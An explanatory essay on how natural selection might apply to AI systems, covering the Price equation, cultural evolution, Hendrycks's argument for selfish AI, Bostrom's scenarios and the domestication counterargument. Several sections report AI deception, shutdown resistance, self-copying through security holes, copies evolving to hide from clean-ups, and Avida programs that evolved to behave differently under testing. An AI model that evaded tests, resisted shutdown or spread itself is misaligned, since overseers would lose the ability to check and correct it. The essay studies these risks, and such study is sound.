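# Selection pressures after AI: what carries over from cultural evolution to self-copying machines

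## What selection needs, and what changes when AIs are the things copied

Cultural evolution is the change in what people know, value and do as they learn from one another. Languages, recipes, religious rules, farming methods and ideas about the right family size pass from person to person, and some spread while others die out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007) traces the modern study of it to the 1970s and early 1980s, when researchers began to describe culture with models adapted from the biology of inheritance.

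AI systems produce, pass on and filter many of the ideas that people take from one another. People also copy the AI systems themselves. A company can run a trained model on one computer or on thousands, alter it, or retire it. Software that copied itself without permission, or machines that built more machines, would leave people with less control over the copying. Researchers disagree about which traits would then spread, and whether the things people value would be among them. Much of that disagreement is about how strictly the theory of natural selection applies, so it helps to state the theory exactly.

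### Three conditions and one equation

In *The Units of Selection*, Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions. Individuals in a population differ (variation). Different variants survive and reproduce at different rates (differences in fitness). Parents and offspring resemble each other in the traits that cause those different rates (heredity). Lewontin argued that a population will evolve while all three conditions hold.

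Selection requires neither genes nor scarcity. Lewontin, a geneticist, noted that cultural inheritance would work as well as any other kind. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use are still under selection if one divides faster, because its share of the total keeps rising.

Even bare molecules can meet the conditions for selection. Lewontin describes experiments in which Sol Spiegelman and colleagues put strands of RNA in a test tube with raw materials and a copying enzyme. Copying errors produced mutants, some of which took over. When the experimenters added a substance that hinders RNA synthesis, one resistant mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original strand every 4.1. Without the substance, both doubled every minute, so the mutant was fitter only when the substance was present.

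Fitness here means the expected number of copies or descendants a thing leaves, regardless of its value to anyone. A replicator, in the broad sense, is anything that exists in copies and whose features affect how many copies there will be. Richard Dawkins, who popularized the word, reserved it for things that copy faithfully. Selection is the change in a population that occurs because some variants have features that lead them to leave more copies than others.

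Lewontin's conditions do not quite guarantee change. In the textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith imagines a species in which tall individuals have slightly more offspring than short ones, but their offspring are slightly shorter than they are. The two effects can cancel, leaving the population unchanged. Biologists separate them using an equation that George Price published in 1970.

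Give each member of a population a number z for the trait of interest and a number w for how many copies it leaves. Let Δz be the difference between the average z of a member's copies and the member's own z. A bar over a letter marks the population average. Then, from one generation to the next:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

The term containing Cov(w, z) is the selection term. It is positive when members with a high z leave more copies than the rest, negative when they leave fewer, and zero when the trait makes no difference. The other term, the transmission term, is the average change in z during copying, weighted by how many copies each member leaves. Biased transmission occurs when copies consistently differ from their originals in one direction.

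A small example shows how selection and biased transmission add up. Nine tenths of a population hold some value, say honesty toward strangers (z = 1), and have a fitness of 1.0. One tenth lack it (z = 0) and have a fitness of 1.1, because dishonesty gives a slight advantage. Average fitness is 1.01 and the covariance between fitness and z is −0.009, so selection lowers the average of z by about 0.009 in one generation, from 0.900 to 0.891. If 2% of the holders' copies also lose the value in copying, biased transmission lowers the average by about a further 0.018, twice as much as selection does, to 0.873.

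Selection depends on differences, so its effect grows as the population becomes more mixed, and it exceeds the effect of the leak once fewer than four fifths of the population hold the value. If everyone held the value at the start, selection would have nothing to act on, but the 2% would still be lost.

A value can become less common even while selection favours it. If its holders have a fitness of 1.1, the others have a fitness of 1.0, and the loss stays at 2%, the holders' share still falls from 90% and settles at 78%.

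Geneticists can usually ignore the transmission term. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* (Nettle, 2020) explains that this is because cells copy DNA the same way whatever it encodes, and mutations are random with respect to function. Biologists who see a steady trend can therefore infer selection. That inference fails for culture, and there is no obvious reason to expect it to hold for AI.

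The Price equation rearranges counts that have already been collected, so by itself it predicts nothing about the generation after next. The percentages above stay fixed only because we assumed they would in the example.

### What chance adds

Drift, in the strict sense, is change in a population through chance in copying, with no variant favoured. (The economist Robin Hanson uses "cultural drift" for something else, the movement of a culture's norms away from what helps the culture survive, when selection among cultures is too weak to correct it.)

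If luck alone decides who leaves copies in the same population, where nine tenths are holders, the holders' share will typically move about 3 percentage points up or down when the next generation has 100 members. With 10,000 members it will move about 0.3 points, and with a million about 0.03. Selection in the example changed the share by 0.9 points, so luck would outweigh it for a while in the population of 100 but would hardly be noticeable in the population of a million. Drift has no consistent direction, but it can do lasting harm, because a variant that dies out by accident stays gone until somebody reinvents it.

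The strength of drift depends on what counts as a member of the population. If a dozen AI models each run in millions of copies, and all the copies of a model are kept or discarded together, then the population size that matters for drift is closer to a dozen than to millions.

Drift is also harder to separate from selection than the textbook definitions suggest. An organism with an equal chance of leaving no offspring or ten has an expected number of five, though it will never have five. If we use actual offspring counts in the Price equation, the selection term includes the effects of luck. Godfrey-Smith is a little suspicious of the distinction between drift and selection, because the events that biologists call accidents have ordinary physical causes too. In practice, one looks for a regular link between a feature and success over many cases.

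### How culture evolves

Children inherit genes from their parents and also learn from them. They learn from teachers and other elders too, which specialists call oblique transmission, and from peers. Horizontal transmission, in the broad sense, is the passing of features between any members of a population who are not parent and offspring, and it is common in cultures.

Learners are selective about whom they copy. Boyd and Richerson, two founders of the field, argue that it is easier to see who is successful than to work out why, so copying successful or prestigious people wholesale is a reasonable bet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites fieldwork in Fiji in which people seen as good at one thing, such as growing yams, were also asked about unrelated things, such as fishing. People also copy the majority. In the technical sense, conformist bias means being more likely to copy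 the majority than its share of the population would predict. In a model by Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd, conformity keeps a common practice common even when each learner copies badly, because it pulls stray versions back toward the common one. Some philosophers think the evidence for both biases is weaker than it first appears.

Over many generations, such copying can produce things that nobody designed. Manioc, a starchy root, releases cyanide unless people process it at length. Processing removes the bitter taste before it removes the poison, and the symptoms appear long after the meal. Henrich argues that no one person, however clever, could have worked out the procedure, and that it must have accumulated in small steps that people kept without knowing why they worked.

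Some ideas spread simply because they are easy to remember. Nettle simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each singer learning from five singers of the previous generation. In the first run, learners favored singers with simple, predictable songs. In the second, they chose teachers at random, but forgot details and filled the gaps with something more obvious. In the third, singers with complicated songs had prestige and attracted the most pupils, but the pupils simplified what they heard. Songs grew simpler in all three runs, along nearly identical curves. Selection caused the change in the first run, played no part in the second, and worked against it in the third.

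Laboratory experiments support the same conclusion. In a transmission chain, one person hears a story or learns an invented language and reproduces it for the next person, who does the same. Everyone has exactly one successor, so there can be no selection. Yet regular grammar and familiar rhythms emerge within a few steps. The experiments therefore show that biased transmission can produce such patterns on its own, but not how much it contributed to them in history.

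Groups compete as well. Darwin suggested that a tribe with many courageous and faithful members would defeat a tribe with few, even if courage put the individual at a disadvantage. Culture is central to Richerson and Boyd's modern version, in which norms and punishments make members of a group alike and keep groups different from one another, and groups with more cooperative norms win out. But group selection doesn't explain every case where one group outdoes another. A herd of fast deer will outbreed a herd of slow deer simply because each fast deer does better. Selection between groups can explain a norm that disadvantages its followers only if it is stronger than the selection against that norm within groups.

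All this allows a practice to spread even when it leaves people with fewer children, which genes passed only from parent to child could hardly do. In the nineteenth century, the average number of children per Italian woman fell from about five to two. Natural selection is an implausible explanation, since these women could surely have raised more than two healthy children. Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman proposed instead that women learned to have smaller families from peers and from their mothers' generation. If daughters had learned only from their own mothers, large families would have kept their advantage, because women with more children have more daughters to teach.

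A cultural trait has its own fitness, the number of people who take it up, and this can diverge from the number of children its holders have. Nettle adds that the two might diverge regularly where prestige goes to people with demanding careers, which leave less time for children. The people others imitate most will then have small families, and the trait spreads when other people's children adopt it.

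This kind of accounting works only when ancestors and descendants can be counted. Nettle describes two colleagues working out a theory. One suggests an idea, the other drafts it, the first objects, and the second revises. Each has influenced the other several times, so we can't say which is the ancestor. In such cases fitness has no clear value, and the Price equation can't be applied.

### More or less Darwinian

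Godfrey-Smith's answer to such cases is to treat "Darwinian" as a matter of degree. O'Connor (2012), in *Peter Godfrey-Smith, Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, a review of the book that set out the scheme, lists five dimensions on which to place a population:

- fidelity of heredity, or how closely offspring resemble parents
- abundance of variation
- competition, or how far one member's success comes at another's expense
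- smoothness of the fitness landscape, where small changes in a thing make small changes in its success
- dependence on intrinsic character, or how far success comes from a thing's own features rather than from where it happens to be

Populations with high values on these are the standard cases, the ones that produce eyes and wings. *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011), a set of reviews with Godfrey-Smith's replies, describes what goes wrong in other populations. When fidelity is very low, copying errors wipe out improvements faster than they accumulate. When success hardly depends on a thing's own features, the population only drifts. On a rugged fitness landscape, a population gets stuck on a poor design because every small change makes it worse.

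A population can also lose its Darwinian character over time, which Godfrey-Smith calls de-Darwinizing. The cells of a human body divide, vary and die, but whether a cell leaves descendants in the next human generation depends on whether it belongs to the line that makes eggs and sperm, and little on its own traits. In cancer, the old competition between cells returns. Something similar to de-Darwinizing could happen to AI systems if ownership, contracts or regulation determined which of them ran in large numbers, regardless of the systems' traits.

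In *SFI Cultural Evolution Workshop*, a summary of a 2014 meeting in Santa Fe, Godfrey-Smith adds three dimensions for culture. Culture becomes less Darwinian as people understand more of what they copy, as a central authority directs more of the changes, and as change comes in leaps rather than small steps. People who understand their tools well enough can improve them on purpose, and then blind trial and retention explains less.

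None of these dimensions has a standard measure. O'Connor points out that a landscape that is moderately rugged throughout could get the same average score as one that is half flat and half jagged, though populations would evolve quite differently on them. Godfrey-Smith accepts this and offers the scheme as an aid to thinking.

These dimensions are useful for thinking about AI. *The Selfish Machine*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, applies them and finds AI development some way from the standard case. Developers borrow improvements from one another, so lines of descent mix. New systems can differ from old ones by large, planned jumps. Most importantly, people with some understanding of the technology choose the changes, and later AI systems may do so. This description is fair, and it weakens any direct inference from the behaviour of wild animals to the behaviour of AI. But AI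 could still change quickly or for the worse, because directed redesign belongs in the transmission term, which has no upper limit and no built-in direction.

### Hosts, hardware and factories

A cultural trait needs human hosts to notice it, remember it and act on it. Nettle stresses that people seldom copy for the sake of copying. They have some other goal, such as cooking dinner or impressing a neighbour, and each host alters the trait to suit that goal. The trait also needs hosts to persist, so a custom that ruins its followers lasts only if it keeps gaining new ones.

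A software replicator needs access to a computer and electricity, much as Spiegelman's RNA needed enzyme, which somebody had to keep adding to the tube for the RNA to multiply. Nobody has to understand or like the software for it to spread. It can be copied from machine to machine without any errors, and people disagree about whether such exact copying would end selection. Most computer viruses already spread this way, and Boudry and Friederich count them as marginal cases of natural selection because they do not vary.

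A machine that built its own kind would need ore, energy and the means to turn them into parts. Dennett's review distinguishes formal from material replication. In formal replication, a pattern is copied, but the new body comes from somewhere else. When Craig Venter's laboratory put a genome it had written into a bacterium, Godfrey-Smith remarked that the result had a formal parent and a material parent. Software has only formal parents, since people build the computers. A self-building machine would supply both the pattern and the body, ending the last necessary human contribution.

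### Three cases to keep apart

In machine-mediated culture, AI systems produce, pass on or filter human ideas and practices. In *Machine culture*, Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues (2023) argue that this affects variation, transmission and selection, since image generators recombine old motifs, chatbots teach, and recommendation systems pick what people see. Ideas are still the things being copied, and people are still among their hosts. If chatbots make everyone's prose more alike, the ideas have changed, but we can infer little from that about which chatbots will be around in ten years.

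Under a breeder regime, the AIs are the replicators, and people decide which of them to copy, change or retire. Boudry and Friederich compare this to the domestication of animals, where the breeder may well prefer docility. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models a case in which AI systems write their own successors and people decide only how much computing power each successor gets. In Price equation terms, people set the fitnesses and the AIs determine transmission. A breeder who controls only the fitnesses can select for a value and still see its share fall, as in the earlier example.

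Under an ecosystem regime, no person decides which AIs are copied. An AI leaves copies only if it finds hardware, energy or income in an open environment. Boudry and Friederich describe this as AIs "going feral". They reject the argument that ordinary market competition must breed selfish machines, but they agree that this situation could be gravely dangerous.

Real arrangements may mix the two regimes. A firm that keeps whichever model earns the most is formally a breeder, even if nobody there ever thinks about the model's character. One way to tell the regimes apart is to ask what happens when the responsible people decide that a certain AI should no longer be copied. Under a breeder regime the copying stops, whereas in an ecosystem the decision is one more selection pressure, and the AIs best at surviving such decisions remain.

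## The case that competition favours AIs with traits people do not value

The best-known argument that competition will spread harmful AIs comes from Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. Either claim could be true without the other. Selection might be strong but favour helpful AIs, if customers chose which AIs to copy and copied only the helpful ones. Or selection might tend to produce selfish AIs but have little effect while developers kept control.

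"Selfish" here means any behaviour that helps an agent's own information to spread, often at the expense of others. It requires no bad intentions. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by other males, because the mothers are then ready to mate sooner. A gene for sparing the cubs would leave fewer copies. By the same standard, an AI that takes over somebody's job often behaves selfishly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), a later restatement of the argument, also counts AIs as selfish if they help people build more intelligent but less understandable successors.

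This definition of selfishness is broad enough that it might cover a popular translation program, so it is hardly surprising that selfish AIs would spread. The alarming part of the argument concerns narrower traits, such as deception, resistance to being switched off and the pursuit of power.

### How competition would do the selecting

Hendrycks begins by arguing that AIs will meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. AIs will vary, because an army, a bank and a household want different things from them. They will inherit features, because companies modify existing models, imitate their rivals' designs and reuse data even when they train a new model from scratch. Some will spread more than others, because people adopt and imitate the ones that work best. Hendrycks stresses that inheritance requires only some similarity between one generation and the next, so rapid redesign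 doesn't rule out selection.

Then firms start to compete. Suppose one company instructs its AI never to break the law, while a rival instructs its AI not to get caught breaking it. The rival's AI has all the options the first one has, plus some profitable illegal ones. It may seldom use them, but it earns more when it does. The cautious company loses business or loosens its own instructions.

Competition also weakens supervision. Staff check the AI's work carefully at first, but after months without a correction the checking looks like a waste of money. Firms that drop it move faster. They give the AI vaguer tasks, such as "find new ways to make money", along with control of bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Governments face similar pressure from rival governments.

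Traits that nobody asked for can spread under these conditions. If buyers can't tell a useful AI from one that merely seems useful, they will adopt both. An AI that a company relies on for its daily operations is more likely to still be running in five years than one that is easy to switch off. An AI with more money and influence may also do its owner's work better, which gives the owner a reason to keep it. As AIs take over the design of new AIs, people have less control over what the next generation is like. Hendrycks adds that many generations of AI could pass in minutes, while a human generation takes decades.

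The argument is weakest where it moves from competition to crime. Breaking a rule gives an advantage only if the gains outweigh the fines, lawsuits and lost customers, and Hendrycks's example includes that condition. How strongly competition favours dishonest AIs therefore depends on how well courts and customers detect dishonesty.

His historical evidence supports the narrower point that researchers gave up transparency for performance, partly because of competition. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, followed explicit rules that its engineers could inspect. AlphaZero later learned chess by playing against itself, and became much stronger and much harder to understand. But we can't infer from this whether deceptive systems outcompete honest ones.

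### Why animal altruism might not protect people

Natural selection also produces altruism. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for hungry members of their group, and sterile worker ants spend their lives raising another ant's young. Hendrycks accepts this but argues that the usual explanations for altruism would not apply to how advanced AIs treat people.

Reciprocity is one explanation for why people help others. I help you because you will help me later, or because others will hear that I'm helpful. This works only while the other party has something to offer. Hendrycks observes that people rarely form such relationships with ravens, and AIs that could do everything better than people might have as little reason to form them with us. Those AIs could still trade favours and build reputations with each other.

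Kin selection explains why animals help their relatives. The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out that a gene for helping spreads if r × b > c, where r is the animals' relatedness, b the benefit to the recipient, and c the loss to the helper. For full siblings r is one half, so the benefit must be more than twice the loss. Between a person and an AI, r is roughly zero, so no benefit is large enough. Hendrycks remarks that we are much more closely related to cows than to AIs, and that we would not like AIs to treat us as we treat cows. AIs would be far more closely related to one another, especially if they were copies of the same model.

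Group selection would help people only if mixed groups of people and AIs did better than groups of AIs alone, which they would not do if people slowed them down. Competition between groups can also make outsiders worse off. Chimpanzees, for example, cooperate within their troop but attack other troops.

Hendrycks also argues against relying on more intelligent AIs to work out that harming people is wrong. This would protect people only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and AIs act on them. The second assumption might fail, for example, if a utilitarian AI concluded that the space and energy people use would produce more pleasure if digital minds used them. Hendrycks thinks each assumption could be right, but that it would be foolish to bet humanity's future on all of them.

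These reasons cast doubt on whether altruism towards people would appear by itself, but people might still be able to design it in. Hendrycks is more hopeful about training incentives, an artificial conscience, and institutions in which cooperative AIs restrain the others. Several of his reasons also apply only once AIs outperform people at nearly everything, and until then people have plenty to offer in return.

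### Losing what people value without any deception

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a different danger in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), one that involves no lying or violence. People enjoy music, jokes, sport, friendship and conversation for their own sake. Bostrom suggests that many of these activities exist because they helped our ancestors leave descendants. A good dancer or storyteller, for example, displays health and intelligence in a way that is hard to fake.

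The benefits of activities such as dancing and joking may not always outweigh the resources they use. Digital minds might prove their abilities through a direct test, and acquire new skills by copying them. A mind that worked without pause and never danced or joked would then have more resources left for making copies of itself. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, such minds dominate the future and do endless dull work.

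In his other scenario, there may be no minds left in any sense we care about. Uploads, human minds running on computers, hand over one mental task after another to specialised software because the software does it better. A human brain keeps its abilities together in one skull, but separate modules may be more efficient once they can easily exchange information. Eventually there could be a highly sophisticated economy with no conscious beings in it, even though each step towards it was a sensible choice for whoever made it.

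Bostrom worries that competition could eliminate slack, the resources a replicator can use for ends other than its own survival and copying without being displaced. A rough calculation shows how fast this could happen. Suppose 99% of a population spends time on art and friendship, and as a result each leaves 5% fewer copies per generation than members of the remaining 1%. If that gap stays the same, their share of the population will fall to 1% after about 180 generations. That would take some 4,500 years at 25 years per generation, or about three and a half years for digital minds that copied themselves once a week.

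The 5% figure is invented, and the conclusion depends on it. Friendship might raise productivity more than it reduces it, or competition might be too weak for a small disadvantage to matter. Bostrom offered his scenarios as possibilities rather than forecasts. But if he is right about the disadvantages, rules against lying or stealing would not help, because the minds that displaced us would have done neither. He concluded that under some conditions only global coordination could prevent this outcome, probably through a singleton, a single decision-making order that no rival could challenge.

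### Evolvable AI

Hendrycks and Bostrom reason mostly from general principles, while *Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, PNAS, 2026) argues from biology and from experiments with evolving software. Viktor Müller studies the evolution of viruses, Luc Steels is an AI researcher, and Eörs Szathmáry is an evolutionary biologist known for his work on major transitions, which are rare reorganisations of life such as the change from single cells to bodies. They define evolvable AI as AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution.

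Parts of this already exist, and *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, in The Brighter Side of News, lists several of the paper's examples. Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt improve the instructions given to a language model by repeatedly varying them and keeping the best. AutoML-Zero evolved short programs from basic mathematical operations and rediscovered some central ideas of machine learning. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that rewrites itself and tests the results. All of these systems belong to the breeder regime, because people choose the tests and control the copying.

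The paper gives two main reasons why AI could evolve faster than organisms. First, an AI could write what it has learned into the version it passes on, whereas a blacksmith's children don't inherit the muscles built up at the forge. Biologists call this passing on of acquired traits Lamarckian inheritance. Second, an AI could add published code to itself, much as bacteria sometimes become resistant to an antibiotic by picking up a gene from an unrelated species instead of waiting for the right mutation. A language model might even work out which function it lacked and look for it.

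These mechanisms would speed up change without determining its direction. An AI that can borrow any code could become more honest as quickly as it could become less honest. The prediction of selfishness comes from the other half of the paper, on the ecosystem regime, where nobody rewards good behaviour as such. Only the number of copies a variant leaves determines whether it spreads, and a variant that steals computing time or evades a restriction leaves more copies than one that doesn't. Müller and colleagues therefore treat selfish behaviour as the default whenever multiplication, heredity, variation and selection are all present in an open environment.

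Doing harm in this way requires neither great intelligence nor hostility. The rabies virus changes the behaviour of mammals so that they spread it. Ancient bacteria made much of the planet uninhabitable for earlier forms of life when they began to release oxygen. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that people and AIs use some of the same resources, so an efficient self-copying system would eventually take some that people need.

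Attempts to remove such a system could make it worse. A program might have a million unwanted copies, of which 100 have a heritable feature that helps them hide. If each clean-up deletes 99% of the ordinary copies but only half of the hidden ones, and the survivors then multiply back to a million, the hidden copies' share rises from 0.01% to 0.5% after one clean-up, 20% after two and 93% after three. Doctors see the same effect when they use antibiotics without killing every bacterium. Even Boudry, who likens AI development to domestication, accepts this point in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*.

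The paper also warns about the breeder regime, although it describes this regime as less dangerous. Developers breed AIs for cognitive ability, which might help an AI escape, whereas farmers could safely breed cows for milk because producing more milk doesn't help a cow escape.

Müller and colleagues acknowledge that people still maintain the systems and that the self-improving ones run in closed test environments. Their paper described known agents as incapable of full self-replication. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026), a letter published a few months later, cited experiments in which models had copied themselves by exploiting security holes. If those copies do not yet vary and compete, they meet only part of the definition.

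They also suggest that AI may be starting a new major transition, a larger claim with less support. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) notes that the trends they cite, such as growing complexity, also occur on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution.

### Parasites, and programs that stopped copying when tested

Much of the evidence about ecosystems comes from digital evolution, in which researchers let small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. The most famous example is Tierra, which the ecologist Tom Ray built around 1990. Ray wrote a program of 80 instructions that did nothing except copy itself, and placed it in a block of empty memory. The system introduced random errors into the programs and, when the memory filled up, deleted some of them, mostly the oldest. Ray set no goal for the programs, so those that copied themselves fastest and avoided deletion became common.

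Programs of 45 instructions soon appeared. They were too short to contain the copying routine, so they ran the routine of a longer program nearby. These parasites copied themselves quickly but couldn't survive without hosts. *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (2017) recounts that resistant hosts evolved next, followed by "hyperparasites" that used the parasites for their own reproduction. Cooperative programs also evolved, and then cheats that exploited them.

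The rules of the world mattered a great deal. *Ab Initio Modeling of Ecosystems with Artificial Life* describes an earlier attempt by Steen Rasmussen at Los Alamos, in which programs kept overwriting their neighbours and the populations quickly died. Ray fixed this by preventing programs from overwriting each other's memory. He still let any program read and run another's code, which the parasites exploited.

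Charles Ofria encountered a subtler problem in Avida, a later system inspired by Tierra. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of researchers' stories, includes it. Organisms in Avida can speed up their copying by performing simple tasks. Ofria was studying how they cope with high mutation rates and needed their copying speed to stay constant. So whenever a mutation occurred, the system measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

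This worked for a while, but then copying speeds began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then copied at full speed in the main environment.

Ofria changed the test to use the same random inputs as the main environment, which helped, but not enough. Organisms evolved that performed the speed-boosting tasks at random, only some of the time. One that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each line of descent in the main environment and deleting any organism that became faster than its ancestors.

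These programs were far too simple to be cunning or to have picked up habits from human writing, so the results show that parasitism and test evasion can arise from copying, variation and a suitable opportunity alone. Ofria's case is especially relevant to AI developers because he was acting as a breeder. By deleting the programs that failed his test, he selected for whatever passed it. He eventually stopped the evasion, but he had fuller access to every organism than any regulator would have to AIs on the open internet.

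Such experiments can't show how likely or how fast any of this would be in modern AI. Ray designed his programming language so that random changes would often leave a working program, but most improvements to today's AI aren't random. Tierra had no customers or courts, and its parasites exploited other programs, not people. It also fell well short of open-ended evolution, which was part of Ray's own criterion for life, and *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life* judges that it failed that criterion.

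### What selection favours in a market of language models

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) tests both of Hendrycks's claims on a small scale. The experiment used populations of 20 AI agents that earned money by doing arithmetic with five-digit numbers. All the agents ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their written instructions. When an agent went bankrupt, the model made its replacement by rewriting the instructions of one of the five most profitable survivors.

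Agents in two markets earned 100 units of currency for every answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost them 500. In the other, mistakes were free, but agents paid for each token (a fragment of text) they produced. The agents never learned the rules, received no feedback and had no memory, so they couldn't have planned a response to the rules.

After 25 rounds, average accuracy in the first market had risen from 37% to 94%. In the second, it had fallen from 37% to 10%, and the amount of text had dropped by about half. Agents got sums right by writing out their working, which cost money, so accuracy declined in the second market even though nobody had rewarded wrong answers.

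Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a version in which they removed agents at random. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. The increase could have been due to chance, but it may mean that rewriting the instructions tends to make agents more careful. If so, selection in the second market overcame that tendency.

The experiment supports the claim that selection can act on AIs under very simple conditions, even when nobody picks the winners. It gives less support to the claim that selection favours selfishness in general, since the same model evolved in opposite directions under two payment rules. The second market also had no customers, who would soon leave a real arithmetic service that was wrong nine times out of ten. Customers would give less protection to qualities they can't easily check, such as the honesty of an AI's advice.

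## The case that AI is bred rather than wild

Dog breeding meets all three of Lewontin's conditions. Dogs differ in temperament, puppies take after their parents, and breeders let some dogs have far more puppies than others. Most of the resulting dogs are gentler than wolves. Boudry and Friederich build their reply to Hendrycks on this example. If wolves and cocker spaniels both meet the conditions, we can't tell whether AI will become selfish by showing that it meets them too.

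Boudry and Friederich object that Hendrycks changes the meaning of "natural selection" partway through his argument. He uses Lewontin's broad sense, which includes breeding, to show that AI is subject to selection. He then relies on a narrower sense, selection that nobody directs, to conclude that it will produce selfishness. Hendrycks does say in an appendix that the difference between natural and artificial selection has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that the difference doesn't affect the definition, but they think it is crucial for predicting which traits will spread.

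### Who controls reproduction

Biologists usually call an animal population domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats only partly qualify, since most choose their own mates. Animals that escape and breed without human control have gone feral. By this criterion AI is still domesticated, because companies decide which models to develop, release and withdraw.

Whoever controls reproduction can select against traits that would help an animal in the wild. Aggression may help a stray dog get food, but owners usually put down a dog that attacks people, or at least don't breed from it. Boudry and Friederich see AI companies doing much the same. When a chatbot encourages suicide or urges a journalist to leave a spouse, its makers hurry to retrain it.

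But domestication doesn't guarantee safety. People bred some fighting dogs to be vicious, and an American Bully XL can seriously endanger even its owner. An army that kept only its most lethal AIs would have domesticated AIs in the same sense. Breeders can also create dangers by accident. Potato growers who knew nothing about genetics sometimes reactivated a dormant gene and ended up with a poisonous crop.

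The dog example also shows how little we learn from Hendrycks's broad definition of selfishness. One could say that cocker spaniel genes manipulate people into copying them by producing floppy ears. Boudry and Friederich consider this misleading, though not strictly wrong, because human taste already explains the ears. An AI that spreads because people like it is "selfish" only in the sense that a spaniel's genes are.

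Dogs still bite and cattle still panic at slaughter, because thousands of years of breeding haven't removed the instincts of their wild ancestors. AI has no wild ancestors from which to inherit such instincts. Organisms die unless they keep repairing and feeding themselves, and Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that their values evolved to serve that need. An AI doesn't repair or feed itself, since the staff of a data centre keep the power on, so he sees no reason for it to develop a drive to survive or dominate.

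But language models learn from text written by evolved creatures, and plenty of that text is about lying and ambition. Boudry himself uses this to explain why some models seem deceptive, saying that they continue a story about a rogue AI as they would continue a romance. He may be right, but a model that acts out such a story with access to a bank account could still do harm.

### Changes made on purpose

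Boudry and Friederich give two other reasons for calling AI evolution weakly Darwinian: developers make large planned changes and borrow from one another. Boudry and Friederich think foresight matters more in choosing which variants to keep than in choosing which to make, because even a breeder who waits for random mutations can discard the dangerous ones.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and adapt each other's. It traced which models developers had made by further training existing ones, and compared the models' published descriptions, such as licence, language and task. Models from the same family resembled each other more than random pairs did, so they have a kind of heredity.

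Two "siblings" made from the same parent, however, tended to be more alike than a parent and its child. If models changed through small random mutations, each sibling would depart from the parent in its own way, and the siblings would differ from each other about twice as much as either differed from the parent. Their similarity suggests that different developers change models in the same direction. Developers can also merge models, so some models have several parents.

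This supports the claim that the changes are directed, at least for the features that appear in a model's description, but it is less reassuring about who directs them. Laufer and colleagues also found that documentation became shorter over the generations and that licences became more permissive, sometimes departing from the parent model's terms. Many people each made a deliberate change for their own reasons, and together those changes left open models as a whole with less documentation, which presumably nobody had decided on.

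### What markets select for

Hendrycks's argument depends on the fact that a market can produce results none of its members intended. Boudry and Friederich reply that customers, regulators and courts determine which products succeed, so fierce competition can make a technology safer.

Aviation is their best example. Airlines compete for passengers who care a great deal about safety, so they publicise their safety records and investigate accidents thoroughly. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Better engineering and national and international regulation also helped make flying safer.

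Their other example is nuclear power, where safety standards rose even though early critics predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would weaken them. Nuclear power now causes very few deaths per unit of energy, even counting its accidents.

Aviation's history comes closer than nuclear power's to showing that competition itself can make an industry safer. An airline's passengers are its customers, and crashes are public, so passengers can punish a careless airline. Households, however, rarely know which reactor their electricity comes from. Boudry and Friederich themselves credit the nuclear trend mostly to the technology's intrinsic safety and to public fear of radiation, which led to strict rules. Nuclear power therefore shows that outsiders can make a competitive industry safe.

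Boudry and Friederich also give two reasons why AI is harder to regulate than reactors or aircraft. Engineers can list the ways a reactor might lose its coolant and check each one, but general-purpose AI could fail or be misused in ways nobody has listed. Engineers also understand reactors and aircraft much better than neural networks. They argue that neither difference would make AI selfish. A product with many uses has to satisfy many kinds of customers and inspectors, and breeders succeeded for millennia without knowing how heredity worked.

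Boudry and Friederich extend the argument to rivalry between countries. They argue that even a hostile government that wants killer robots wants them to obey orders. This is plausible as a claim about what the government wants, but a government in a hurry might still deploy a system before finding out whether it obeys. Boudry and Friederich accept that races can tempt developers to release dangerous, untested products.

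Does competition between firms select for what buyers want, then, or for something nobody chose? El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, investigated this by optimising language models to compete for customers, voters and social media users in simulations. As the models became more successful, they also became less honest:

- Sales rose by 6.3%, and deceptive marketing by 14.0%.
- Vote share rose by 4.9%, and disinformation by 22.3%.
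- Engagement on social media rose by 7.5%, and disinformation by 188.6%.

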